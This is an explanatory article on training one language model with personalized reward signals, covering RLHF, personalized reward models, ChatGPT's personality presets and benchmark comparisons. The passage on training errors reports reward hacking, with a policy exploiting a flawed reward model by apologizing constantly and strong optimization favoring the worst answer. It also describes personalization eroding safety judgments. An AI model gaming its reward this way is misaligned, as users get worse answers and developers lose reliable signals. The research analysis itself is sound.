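# Alignment risks of training one model on many personalized reward signals

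## How one model is trained and adjusted for many users

Personalizing an AI chatbot means fitting its responses to the tastes or needs of the person using it. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network whose weights (billions of learned numbers) determine how likely each possible response is. One set of weights usually serves a very large number of people, who do not all like the same kind of answer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

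Suppose a provider trains its model by rewarding playful answers for one group of users and terse answers for another, and both rewards update the same weights. Each group might get the style it asked for, or both might get a compromise that suits neither. The playfulness might also appear in answers to users who wanted terseness and to users who never chose a style. The outcome depends on how the training works and where in the system the personalization happens.

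### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model to produce what people like. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. In this setting, researchers call the language model the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

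The preference data come in pairs. A rater sees one prompt and two responses and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

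The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r$. Training lowers the loss $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the response the rater chose, and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected. The loss is large when the model scores the rejected response higher.

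If seven raters in ten choose a playful answer over a terse one, the loss is lowest when the playful answer leads by about 0.85 points. The model would learn the same lead if all ten raters mildly favored playfulness and sometimes changed their minds, so training treats the three raters who reliably want terse answers as noise. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the formula can also only represent preferences that fit on a single scale and are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

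In the last step the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the weights so that the better-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself this process would drift toward text that scores highly for reasons no rater had in mind, because the reward model is only a fit to a limited set of comparisons. So developers add a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. As *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) writes it, the goal is the policy

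$$\pi^\star = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of training prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The KL term is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses.

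To apply the formula to the playful and terse groups, suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the training prompt carries the playful group's label, and that group's reward puts the playful answer one point ahead, the best policy multiplies the odds of a playful answer by $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. It then gives the playful answer 88% of the time. Under the terse group's label, the same calculation gives a playful answer 12% of the time. Without the labels, the two rewards cancel if the groups are equally large, so training leaves everyone with the reference model's even split.

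The calculation shows that labels solve the whole problem if the policy can set its behavior under each prompt independently. But a neural network uses the same weights to compute the answer under both labels, so a change that makes playful answers more likely under one can make them more likely under the other.

The terse group has its own reward to counteract drift, but users with no label may not. Both terms of the objective are averages over $\rho$, so the KL penalty only measures drift on prompts that occur in training. If a developer trains a personality only on prompts that ask for it, no part of the objective directly limits how much the model changes for users who did not ask for it.

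### Where personalization can live

The easiest way to personalize a model is to change the text that comes before the conversation. A system prompt tells the model how to behave before the user has typed anything, and a developer can write a different one for each personality. Memory also adds text to the prompt, which the product takes from stored notes about the user or from a search of old chats. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the effect ends when the text is removed.

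Researchers can also change a model's internal activations while it generates text, again without retraining. Lambert describes doing this with persona vectors. To build one, researchers run the model under prompts that bring out a trait and prompts that suppress it, average the activations in each case, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector during generation strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it.

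A reward applied in training changes the weights that all users share, so everyone gets the updated weights, whatever settings they chose. The developer puts a personality's system prompt, or a label for a user or group, before a training question, lets the policy answer, and scores the answer with a reward made for that personality or user. If the score for the same response depends on who is asking, the scorer is called a personalized reward model, and fitting one requires its own methods.

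Users can find it hard to tell this kind of training from plain prompting. In both cases, the user picks "playful" and the system adds a paragraph of instructions before the chat. The difference is whether the model was previously trained with rewards while that paragraph was in its prompt.

A provider could train separate weights for each user, either a full copy of the model or a small add-on that modifies it. One user's reward then cannot affect another user's model, as long as the shared base stays frozen. But this is hard to do at scale, because ten-megabyte add-ons for 1.2 billion people would take 12 petabytes of storage, and the servers would have to load the right one for every request. Someone would also have to check that 1.2 billion slightly different models all behave acceptably.

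Finally, the model can write several answers and a scorer tuned to the user can pick one. This leaves the weights unchanged but requires generating extra answers. The scorer can only choose from what the shared model writes, so if every answer rambles, a user who likes terse answers gets the least rambling one. If the developer then fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers, a training method called rejection sampling, the users' choices do affect the shared weights.

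Two of these arrangements change weights, but only the reward applied in training changes the weights that all users share. The arrangements can also be combined freely. For example, a developer may train a model to respond well to a personality prompt, then use that prompt with memory added.

### What ChatGPT lets its users change

ChatGPT has the best-documented set of controls. OpenAI added preset personalities in 2025 and revised them on November 12 of that year, as announced in *GPT‑5.1* (2025). It renamed Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient, added Professional, Candid and Quirky, and left Cynical and Nerdy unchanged. Including Default, there were then eight. The settings apply to all models and take effect immediately, even in ongoing conversations.

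OpenAI's reason was that tastes in chat style differ between people and even between one person's conversations. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs" (VentureBeat, *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*). The company had learned this when GPT-5 replaced the older GPT-4o and users protested that the new model was less friendly (Engadget, *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*, 2025).

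On December 19, 2025, OpenAI released the ChatGPT controls that Engadget reported on. Users can set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis to more, less or default. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, turning warmth down should make an answer's tone more neutral without changing its length or completeness.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list later changes. On January 22, 2026, the company made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On March 17, it retired the Nerdy preset and moved its users to the default, leaving seven presets. Since then, personalization has grown mostly through memory and instructions that users write themselves. In May, ChatGPT began to draw more on past chats, saved memories, files and connected Gmail accounts for paying users, and in June it started updating its memories automatically. In July, the limit on custom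 instructions rose from 1,500 to 5,000 characters on paid plans.

Rival chatbots have comparable features. Anthropic gave users of its chatbot Claude a menu of writing styles in November 2024, and Google let paying Gemini users have the chatbot refer to earlier conversations in February 2025.

OpenAI tells users that a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. The personality also isn't supposed to affect every output. If a user selects Friendly and asks for code to calculate shipping costs, the code should be ordinary. A saved memory can override the personality if the two conflict.

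OpenAI's own sample answers for its presets suggest that manner and content are not fully separate. Default answers "Technically… maybe" when asked whether one could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, while Candid answers "not really". When someone whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it, Professional says yes, while Efficient says there is too little data to conclude anything. This is thin evidence, because there is only one short sample per preset and a language model can answer the same question differently twice under identical settings. Still, OpenAI chose these examples to show a difference in style, and their conclusions differ too.

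### What companies have said about the training

Much of this adjustment appears to be done through prompting. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality* advises outside developers to define a personality in their prompt instructions and compares the result to ChatGPT's presets. The January 22 release note is titled "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update". Presets can also change mid-conversation on every available model, which is easy to explain if the product just swaps a paragraph of text.

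OpenAI disclosed in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that it had used training as well as prompting for its personality feature. It applied a reward for the Nerdy personality only under the Nerdy prompt, but training on that reward changed the shared weights. A major provider has therefore trained a shared model on a personality-specific reward in a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

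OpenAI has described the reward for only one personality preset, though its phrase "training the model for the personality customization feature" suggests it may have used rewards for others too. It has not said whether the warmth and emoji settings are trained with rewards or only add text to the prompt. Nor has it said that it fits a reward to any individual user. Its privacy settings let people choose whether their content is used to improve its models, so some users' conversations do feed into training, but this does not show that the training treats each user's taste as a separate objective.

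Companies have said somewhat more about character training, the process that gives a model its ordinary personality. Anthropic introduced it with Claude 3, aiming for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Amanda Askell, who worked on it, described the steps in an interview that Lambert quotes. The researchers write down a trait, and the model generates questions that would bring it out, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the description. The process uses no human preference data apart from the researchers' descriptions and checks. OpenAI trains its models to match a public document called the Model Spec. *Open Character Training* (2025) notes that neither company has published the full details.

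### Core character

Character training produces a default persona, the character a model shows when no prompt asks for another. Lambert describes the aim as "a stable, base persona" written into the weights, and reports that such training has proved more robust than prompting.

The default persona is only one of several settings, and a user who picks Cynical replaces it. A model's core character is the set of values, honesty and limits it is meant to keep under every personality and for every user. OpenAI's promise that presets don't change the safety rules concerns this core character.

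Lambert gives an example in which training changed a model's manner but not its limits. Researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and trained versions of it with different personalities. They asked the original and each version where to buy steroids. The original refused in a single flat sentence. The other versions also refused, but the sarcastic one joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches, and the poetic one wrote of rivers carving stone. One question to a handful of versions is not a test, but it illustrates the intended result, in which the model's manner varies while its limits stay fixed.

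A developer has practical reasons to want honesty and refusals to stay the same across settings. Seven presets and four characteristics with three positions each make 567 combinations, even before custom instructions and stored memories are added. Nobody can review the model's conduct in all of them. If honesty and refusals hold everywhere, the developer can test a sample and have some confidence about the rest. But if they change with the settings, testing the default model gives little information about how it will behave for a given customer.

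Lambert thinks companies are more likely to use these methods to capture users' interest than for safety, and he points out that the methods can instill any trait, good or bad. Users' attention may reward traits that the developer would not have written into the core.

The boundary between core character and style also isn't obvious. OpenAI's help page recommends the Candid style for its "honest feedback" when sugarcoating would get in the way. Honesty is among the most central parts of core character, yet some measure of it is offered here as a style option.

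## How a reward model is fitted to one user, and what the fitting costs

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users prefer formal answers and 20% prefer casual ones. For the larger group a formal answer is worth 2 points more than a casual one, and for the smaller group it is worth 2 points less. By the Bradley-Terry formula, someone in the larger group picks the formal answer 88.1% of the time, and someone in the smaller group 11.9% of the time. A developer who pools everyone's choices sees the formal answer win with a frequency of

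$$0.8 \times 0.881 + 0.2 \times 0.119 = 0.728.$$

A single reward model fits this frequency best when it scores the formal answer $\log(0.728/0.272)$, or about 0.99 points, higher. That is half the true lead for the majority, and it has the wrong sign for the minority.

Collecting more choices from the same population doesn't help, because the frequency stays at 72.8%. Overall accuracy also hides the problem, because the pooled model's 73% is an average of 88% for the majority and 12% for the minority. If the developer trains a policy on the pooled reward with the settings from the playful and terse example (a reference model that splits evenly and a $\beta$ of 0.5), every user gets a formal answer 88% of the time. The minority's own reward would have produced casual answers 98% of the time.

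A personalized reward model avoids this. It is trained to lower the same loss, but with a separate reward $r_u$ for each user $u$. However, one person supplies very little data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a January 2024 dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. In PRISM, a research dataset in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers, the average user had 5.7 conversations.

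### Making the score depend on the user

The most direct design is to train a separate reward model for each user on only that user's choices. Other users' preferences can't affect the model, and with enough data this design should be hard to improve on. With only a handful of choices, though, the model fits coincidences. If a user's five favorite answers all happen to mention food, a model with billions of weights can fit those choices by rewarding mentions of food.

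A single model can serve every user if the developer puts a user label in front of the prompt. The model then has to learn what each label means from that user's choices. It has learned nothing about a new user's label, and even for known users, training may fail to connect the label with the user's tastes.

A more elaborate version gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the reward model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe one such design, in which the loss mixes a personal and a shared term:

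$$-\alpha\log\sigma(\Delta_u) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta_0).$$

Here $\Delta_u$ is the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one when the model uses user $u$'s embedding, and $\Delta_0$ is the margin when it uses a generic embedding. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 makes training purely personal, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary pooled training. The shared $\Delta_0$ term lets the model learn from everyone what a good answer looks like, so each user's embedding only has to capture how that user differs. But the shared term also teaches the model the majority's taste, and users who arrive after training have no embedding.

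Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes the user's description from their choices instead of storing one. An encoder network reads the user's past comparisons $D_u$ and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable $z$, a short list of numbers that should summarize the user's taste. A second network, the decoder, scores responses given $z$. Training minimizes

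$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z)-r(x,y_r,z)\big)\big] + \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's choices. The second, weighted by $\kappa$, keeps the encoder's output $q$ close to a standard distribution $p$ shared by all users, which prevents the encoder from memorizing each user. The model can be fitted to a new user without further training by giving the encoder a few of that user's choices.

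The second term also creates the design's main weakness. The encoder can bring the penalty to zero by giving every user the same distribution, and the decoder can still fit most of the data because it sees the full prompt and response. The model then ignores $z$ and becomes a pooled reward model, a failure known as posterior collapse. Kim and Kim (2026) observed this collapse in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On a toy dataset about pets, the encoder placed users with different tastes in separate clusters, but on more complex data with two or four kinds of user, it placed them all in one cluster.

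Kim and Kim also tested for collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair of a user's choices and giving the result to the encoder as a second user with opposite tastes. A collapsed encoder gave both users the same description, while in a working encoder the average of $z$ changed sign. Their remedy adds a term to the loss that is lowest when the two averages point in opposite directions, so an encoder that gives everyone the same description can't minimize it.

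A different way to save data is to assume that all tastes are mixtures of a few ingredients. Reward factorization learns $K$ shared scoring functions $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ and gives each user a set of weights:

$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Suppose one function measures formality and the other brevity. Answer A scores 3 for formality and 1 for brevity, and answer B scores 1 and 2. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives A 2.6 points and B 1.2, while a user with the weights reversed gives A 1.4 and B 1.8. The two users share the same scoring functions and differ only in their weights, which a few choices might be enough to estimate. But the model can't represent a taste that isn't a mixture of the $K$ functions. If the weights have to be positive, for instance, someone who dislikes formality needs a function that rewards casualness.

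Ordinary factorization treats the estimated weights as certain, even if they rest on only three choices. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) instead describe each user by a distribution, which is wide when the data are few or inconsistent. They also shrink the predicted lead from $\mu$ to $\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}$, where $\mu$ is the weighted average of the leads from the $K$ functions and $s^2$ is their weighted variance. For example, if there are two functions with equal weights and they give leads of 3 and −1, then $\mu = 1$ and $s^2 = 4$. The formula reduces the lead to 0.62, so the model predicts a 65% chance that the user picks the first answer rather than 73%.

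Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the weighted mixture but train its starting point. For each user in the training data, their method starts from common weights, adjusts them in a few steps on some of the user's choices, and measures the loss on the rest. It then changes the common weights and the shared functions to reduce that loss, counting the users with the highest losses more heavily. For a new user, the method starts from the trained common weights and needs only a few steps of adjustment.

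### Adapting from examples on the spot

The simplest way to handle a new user is to paste some of their past comparisons into the reward model's prompt, marked "chosen" and "rejected", and let the model infer their taste. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether models trained this way use the marks. They reversed the marks in the examples, so that the prompt described a user with the opposite taste. The models kept 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct before the reversal.

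The models did make some use of the examples. On one dataset, adding them raised one model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models use shortcuts, such as recognizing a user by their earlier questions. That would explain why the same model was right only 53% of the time on new comparisons.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that for some new users, an in-context model stays wrong even with unlimited examples. The model learns one fixed rule for turning average choices into a reward, but the true relation is curved. The error disappeared when they also gave the model the time a person took to choose, which is informative because people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. The proof covers a very small transformer with a single simplified attention layer, so it doesn't show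 that larger models must fail the same way.

Wang and colleagues instead use test-time training, which writes the user's choices into a small set of the reward model's own weights. Let $k_i^c$ and $k_i^r$ be the model's internal activations at the end of the chosen and rejected response in past comparison $i$. For each comparison, the method changes the weights by $\eta\,v\,(k_i^c-k_i^r)^\top$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $v$ is a direction derived from the layer that computes the reward. In the simplified case that the researchers analyze, this changes the score of a new response with activation $k$ by an amount proportional to

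$$\sum_i (k_i^c-k_i^r)\cdot k.$$

A response gains points for resembling what the user chose and loses points for resembling what they rejected. Swapping all the chosen and rejected labels exactly reverses these gains and losses. When the labels were swapped in a test, 78% of the correct predictions changed, compared with 14% for the in-context models. The method alters the reward model's weights, with a separate version for each user, so it doesn't change the policy that writes the answers.

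### How much a few choices can reveal

Some things about a user can't be learned from choices unless the data have the right form. As with the ten raters earlier, the 72.8% frequency could come from an 80/20 split or from a population in which everyone leans toward formality by 0.99 points, and one vote per person isn't enough to distinguish the two. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the general problem, where many explanations fit the same choice frequencies.

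Two votes from each person on similar questions would distinguish the split population from the uniform one. A person's two votes agree 79% of the time in the split population and 60% in the uniform one. It also helps to have people choose among more than two responses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that such choices can show how people's liking for one response correlates with their liking for another, which choices between two responses can't.

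Knowing that two groups exist is easier than knowing which one a person belongs to. A user with a 2-point preference has about a 4% chance of voting against it at least twice in three votes. If the preference is only half a point, the chance is 32%. These figures are for a single trait, while real users care about many, including length, tone and detail.

The votes also have to cover the kinds of requests the reward model will be used on. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that such data allow meaningful comparisons only between responses linked by similar training comparisons. Someone who has rated only recipes has given no direct evidence about how they want medical questions answered, so a personalized reward model's predictions about those answers come from other users or from the base model.

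Sharing data across users can fill many of these gaps, but only if the users weight the underlying reward functions differently. In the earlier example of formality and brevity, if everyone in the data weights the two equally, their choices reveal only the sum of the two functions. The model can't learn either function separately, so it can't fit a user who wants formality without brevity. If some users weight the two differently, the model can use their choices to separate the functions.

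Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, states this as a condition. Let $w_u$ be the vector of user $u$'s weights. If the matrix $\mathbb{E}[w_u w_u^\top]$ has full rank, meaning that the users' weights together cover every direction, any error in the shared functions shows up for at least one user. If a learner then repeatedly fits the data and favors the responses it scores highest, its total error stays bounded however long it runs. Kang's exact condition is weaker, since users only need to cover the directions that could change which response is best for someone. If even this weaker condition fails, according to Kang's lower bound, the total error grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

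These results assume that the model has the right form, that the set of users is fixed, and that each user's best response beats the runner-up by a clear margin. Kang's main simulation had ten users and ran for 400,000 rounds, or 40,000 comparisons per person. The results explain why a varied user base helps in learning the shared part of the model, but they don't imply that three votes are enough to estimate a particular person's preferences.

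### How accurate the designs are now

A September 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues covers most of these designs. Each used the same small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to predict which of two new responses a simulated user prefers. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Design | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
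| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| The same with Kim and Kim's remedy | 52.7% | 58.8% | 50.2% |
| Cai and colleagues' trained starting point | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Most personalized designs barely beat the pooled reward, and some do worse. A second test, with Llama 3.2 1B, gave similar results. The best results come from the researchers' own method, on models far smaller than those companies deploy.

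The simulated users in UF-P-4 care about different qualities, such as helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions, so honesty is a matter of taste in this dataset. That is convenient for testing whether a scorer can tell users apart, but a product that learned these preferences would be more honest with some customers than with others.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers build a dataset. On the version of PersonalLLM that Lee and colleagues used, the pooled reward was right 90.4% of the time, even with the most diverse users, compared with 48.8% in Wang and colleagues' test. Four personalized designs did worse than the pooled reward, scoring between 86.6% and 89.0%, while Lee and colleagues' method reached 95.3%. On PRISM, which has data from real people, the pooled reward scored 60.1% and their method 61.8%.

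Larger models do better, but their scores are hard to interpret. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 test cases built from real users' questions. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's particular requirements and one that avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the reward models and general chatbots tested, picked the right answer at most 75.94% of the time in any of the three subject areas. But in the main test the models didn't see the user's history, so the score measures how often a particular user wants what most people want. Human raters also scored the answers that avoided the user's requirements somewhat lower on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so a model could use these general differences in quality to help it pick the right answer.

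Ma and colleagues also trained several designs on their data with an 8-billion-parameter model. Variational preference learning scored between 58% and 67%, and the pooled reward scored between 58% and 61%. The dataset has only one question per user, so designs that depend on several comparisons from the same person had little data to learn from.

### Dong and colleagues' comparison and the personalization tax

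Accuracy on the user's own choices does not measure what else has changed in the scorer. Dong and colleagues measured both, comparing eight methods on three datasets with Llama 2 7B as the base model. The methods included a pooled reward, one model per user, user labels, embeddings with the mixed loss, and variational preference learning. They also tested retrieval, which puts the three most relevant of the user's past comparisons into the prompt, and group preference optimization, which trains an extra module to predict preferences from a few examples.

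Dong and colleagues first measured how much the users in each dataset disagree. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, level of detail and style, and at least one disagrees with the others on every pair. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models serve as the users and disagree on 87% of pairs. TL;DR contains human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. They used its five most active annotators, who disagree on 49% of pairs. A majority vote matches each TL;DR annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time, but each P-SOUPS user's choices only 51% to 59% of the time.

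Personalization helped more when users disagreed more. On P-SOUPS, where users disagreed most, the gap between methods reached 36%. On TL;DR, all methods except retrieval performed about the same, so a provider would have gained almost nothing from personalization. User embeddings with the mixed loss performed best on every dataset, beating the second-best method, one model per user, by up to 6%. Retrieval performed close to chance. User labels and group preference optimization failed to learn users' preferences in P-SOUPS, and more training data didn't help.

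One of the eight Personal-LLM users agrees with the majority vote only 33% of the time. The pooled reward failed to capture this user's preferences, a dedicated model preserved them, and the embeddings captured them only in part. The embeddings had the best average accuracy, so a provider that chooses a method by average accuracy can still serve a minority badly.

The methods ranked differently for new users. Group preference optimization performed almost as well as dedicated models trained on the full data, though it had only 30 to 300 comparisons from each new user. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user performed barely better than using the pooled reward.

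Dong and colleagues then looked for what they call a personalization tax, a loss of general ability or safety caused by fitting individual preferences. They took a reward model that already handled safety and reasoning well, fine-tuned a copy for each user, and tested the copies on RewardBench, a public benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks the better answer first in chat, reasoning and safety questions. Scores barely changed after fine-tuning on TL;DR. After fine-tuning on P-SOUPS or Personal-LLM, the models predicted their users' choices much better but lost up to 20% on safety and reasoning.

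The experiment doesn't make the cause of the decline clear. Fitting a reward model to a taste that differs from the majority's may also move it away from common standards of quality. Or the new data may have contained few safety questions, so the model lost an ability that training did not maintain. Fine-tuning on TL;DR caused no such decline, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it, but TL;DR also differs from the other datasets in its subject and in using real people's preferences. A useful control would be to fine-tune a pooled reward model on the same P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM data. If it declined as much, personalization would have little to do with the decline.

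There are other reasons to be cautious about the 20% figure. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may retain more of their earlier training. Two of the three datasets are synthetic, and unlike real people, their users never contradict themselves. The researchers measured the tax only for the design with one model per user, so it may be smaller for designs that keep a shared term in the loss. Most importantly, they measured it on reward models, which score answers but don't write them. Even if a reward model ranks a harmful answer above a refusal, whether an assistant would give that answer depends on how strongly the developer trains or steers it with that reward model, and on other rewards and safeguards.

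### When better scores don't give better answers

A personalized reward model is only useful if it leads to answers the user likes more. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models do this. They kept the policy's weights fixed and used reward-guided decoding, in which the policy generates several possible next words at each step and the reward model's scores help select one.

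They compared each reward model's accuracy with "policy accuracy", which is how often the policy and reward model combined rank the user's preferred response higher. On a dataset of simple style preferences, the rank correlation between the two measures (Kendall's tau) was between 0.08 and 0.31. A tau of 1 means both measures rank the methods in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. If one method beats another on reward accuracy, the chance that it also wins on policy accuracy is about 54% at a tau of 0.08 and about 66% at 0.31.

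One factorization method, LoRe, did succeed on this dataset, with 83% reward accuracy and 81% policy accuracy, compared with 62% to 65% for the unguided policy. The training users had supplied about 2,100 comparisons each, and their preferences were simple. On PRISM, which had about 22 comparisons per training user, the pooled reward model was more accurate than every personalized one, at 77.9% against 52.8% to 74.3%. That test used only one comparison for each of the 139 new users. On the full test data, the pooled model still led, but only by 64.5% to 62.7%.

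Ranking two given responses is also easier than writing a good one. To test the writing, Rezk and colleagues built a dataset from researchers' abstracts and the titles they had given them. The system had to write a title for a new abstract, and the researchers measured its word overlap with the author's real title. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, they got these results:

| Method | Reward model accuracy | Word overlap with the real title |
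|---|---|---|
| No personalization | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Retrieved examples of the author's preferences | – | 48.9 |

A gap of almost 20 points in reward accuracy made no difference to the titles. The best method used no reward model. It searched the author's past preferences for relevant examples, put them in the policy's prompt, and beat the best personalized reward by about 3 points. This retrieval method was also ahead with a 3-billion-parameter policy. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the better reward models won, and with the smallest policy, at half a billion parameters, retrieval did slightly worse than no personalization.

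This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, who found retrieval close to useless, and Wang and colleagues, whose in-context models were mostly unaffected by which response the user had chosen. But the models and tasks differ. A scorer has to infer what the user values from marked pairs and apply it to two unfamiliar texts. A policy writing a title can imitate the author's earlier titles, so it may do well without inferring the preference behind them.

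Rezk and colleagues also found a reason earlier research looked more encouraging. Some studies used the same reward model to steer the writing and to judge the result. When Rezk and colleagues repeated this on the titles, the pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. Another model, GenARM, reached 100% with the smaller policies, but for two of those policies the titles it guided overlapped less with the authors' own titles than the unguided ones did.

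Their findings concern reward-guided decoding, which needs sensible scores for unfinished responses, while most reward models have only learned to score complete ones. Other ways of using a reward may depend more closely on its accuracy. When Lee and colleagues had a reward model choose among several complete answers from a policy, their more accurate method also improved the answers most. Ma and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark predicted answer quality better than scores on earlier benchmarks did, both when the reward model chose among finished answers and when it was used to train the policy. But that improvement could still leave the predictions weak if the earlier benchmarks predicted very little. Word overlap with a title is also a narrow measure of what a user wants.

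### What training does with the errors

A reward model can be right about nearly all ordinary answers and still be a bad target for training, because training favors whichever answers score highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model can produce three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third answer, so its scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly but gives its highest score to the rare one, which is the worst of the three.

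The outcome depends on the KL penalty $\beta$, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. The results below come from the same formula for the best policy as in the playful and terse example.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
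| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 |

Mild training improves the answers, but strong training ruins them even though the average reward rises at every step. A developer who watches only the reward would therefore miss the decline.

This also happens in real training runs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to keep apologizing, until training collapsed. A stronger KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit such a flaw, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that reducing optimization pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward.

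A personalized reward fitted to a few choices contains more accidental patterns than a reward fitted to many thousands, and the developer has fewer held-out choices from that user to help find them. If a user happened to choose five answers about food, the resulting policy could bring up food constantly. Factorization avoids some of this by estimating only a few weights per user, but an error in one of the shared functions then affects everyone who gives that function weight.

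The losses that Dong and colleagues measured would matter most at this stage. If a personal scorer has become worse at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, training on it pushes the policy toward the unsafe answers that the scorer wrongly ranks higher, unless another reward counteracts this. The size of the effect is unknown because Dong and colleagues didn't train a policy on the damaged scorers.

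If a developer uses a flawed reward model only to choose among finished answers, replacing the reward model fixes the problem. But replacing it doesn't undo the changes to the weights of a shared policy already trained on its scores.

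## What happens when several rewards train the same weights

Developers can train one policy on several rewards in two ways. They can score every response on several objectives, such as accuracy and brevity, and train on a combination of the scores. Or they can use different rewards for different groups of users, so that a playful response scores higher under one group's label and lower under another's. OpenAI used its Nerdy reward in the second way.

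If one user wants long answers and another wants short ones, a model can satisfy both as long as it can tell them apart and has enough capacity to learn both behaviors. A larger model or more accurate user labels can therefore remove a conflict between users. Neither helps when a developer rewards the same answer for being both long and short, so the developer has to accept a compromise.

### Combining several scores for one answer

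Training maximizes a single number, so a developer with several objectives has to combine their scores first. Researchers call this step scalarization and usually do it with a weighted sum:

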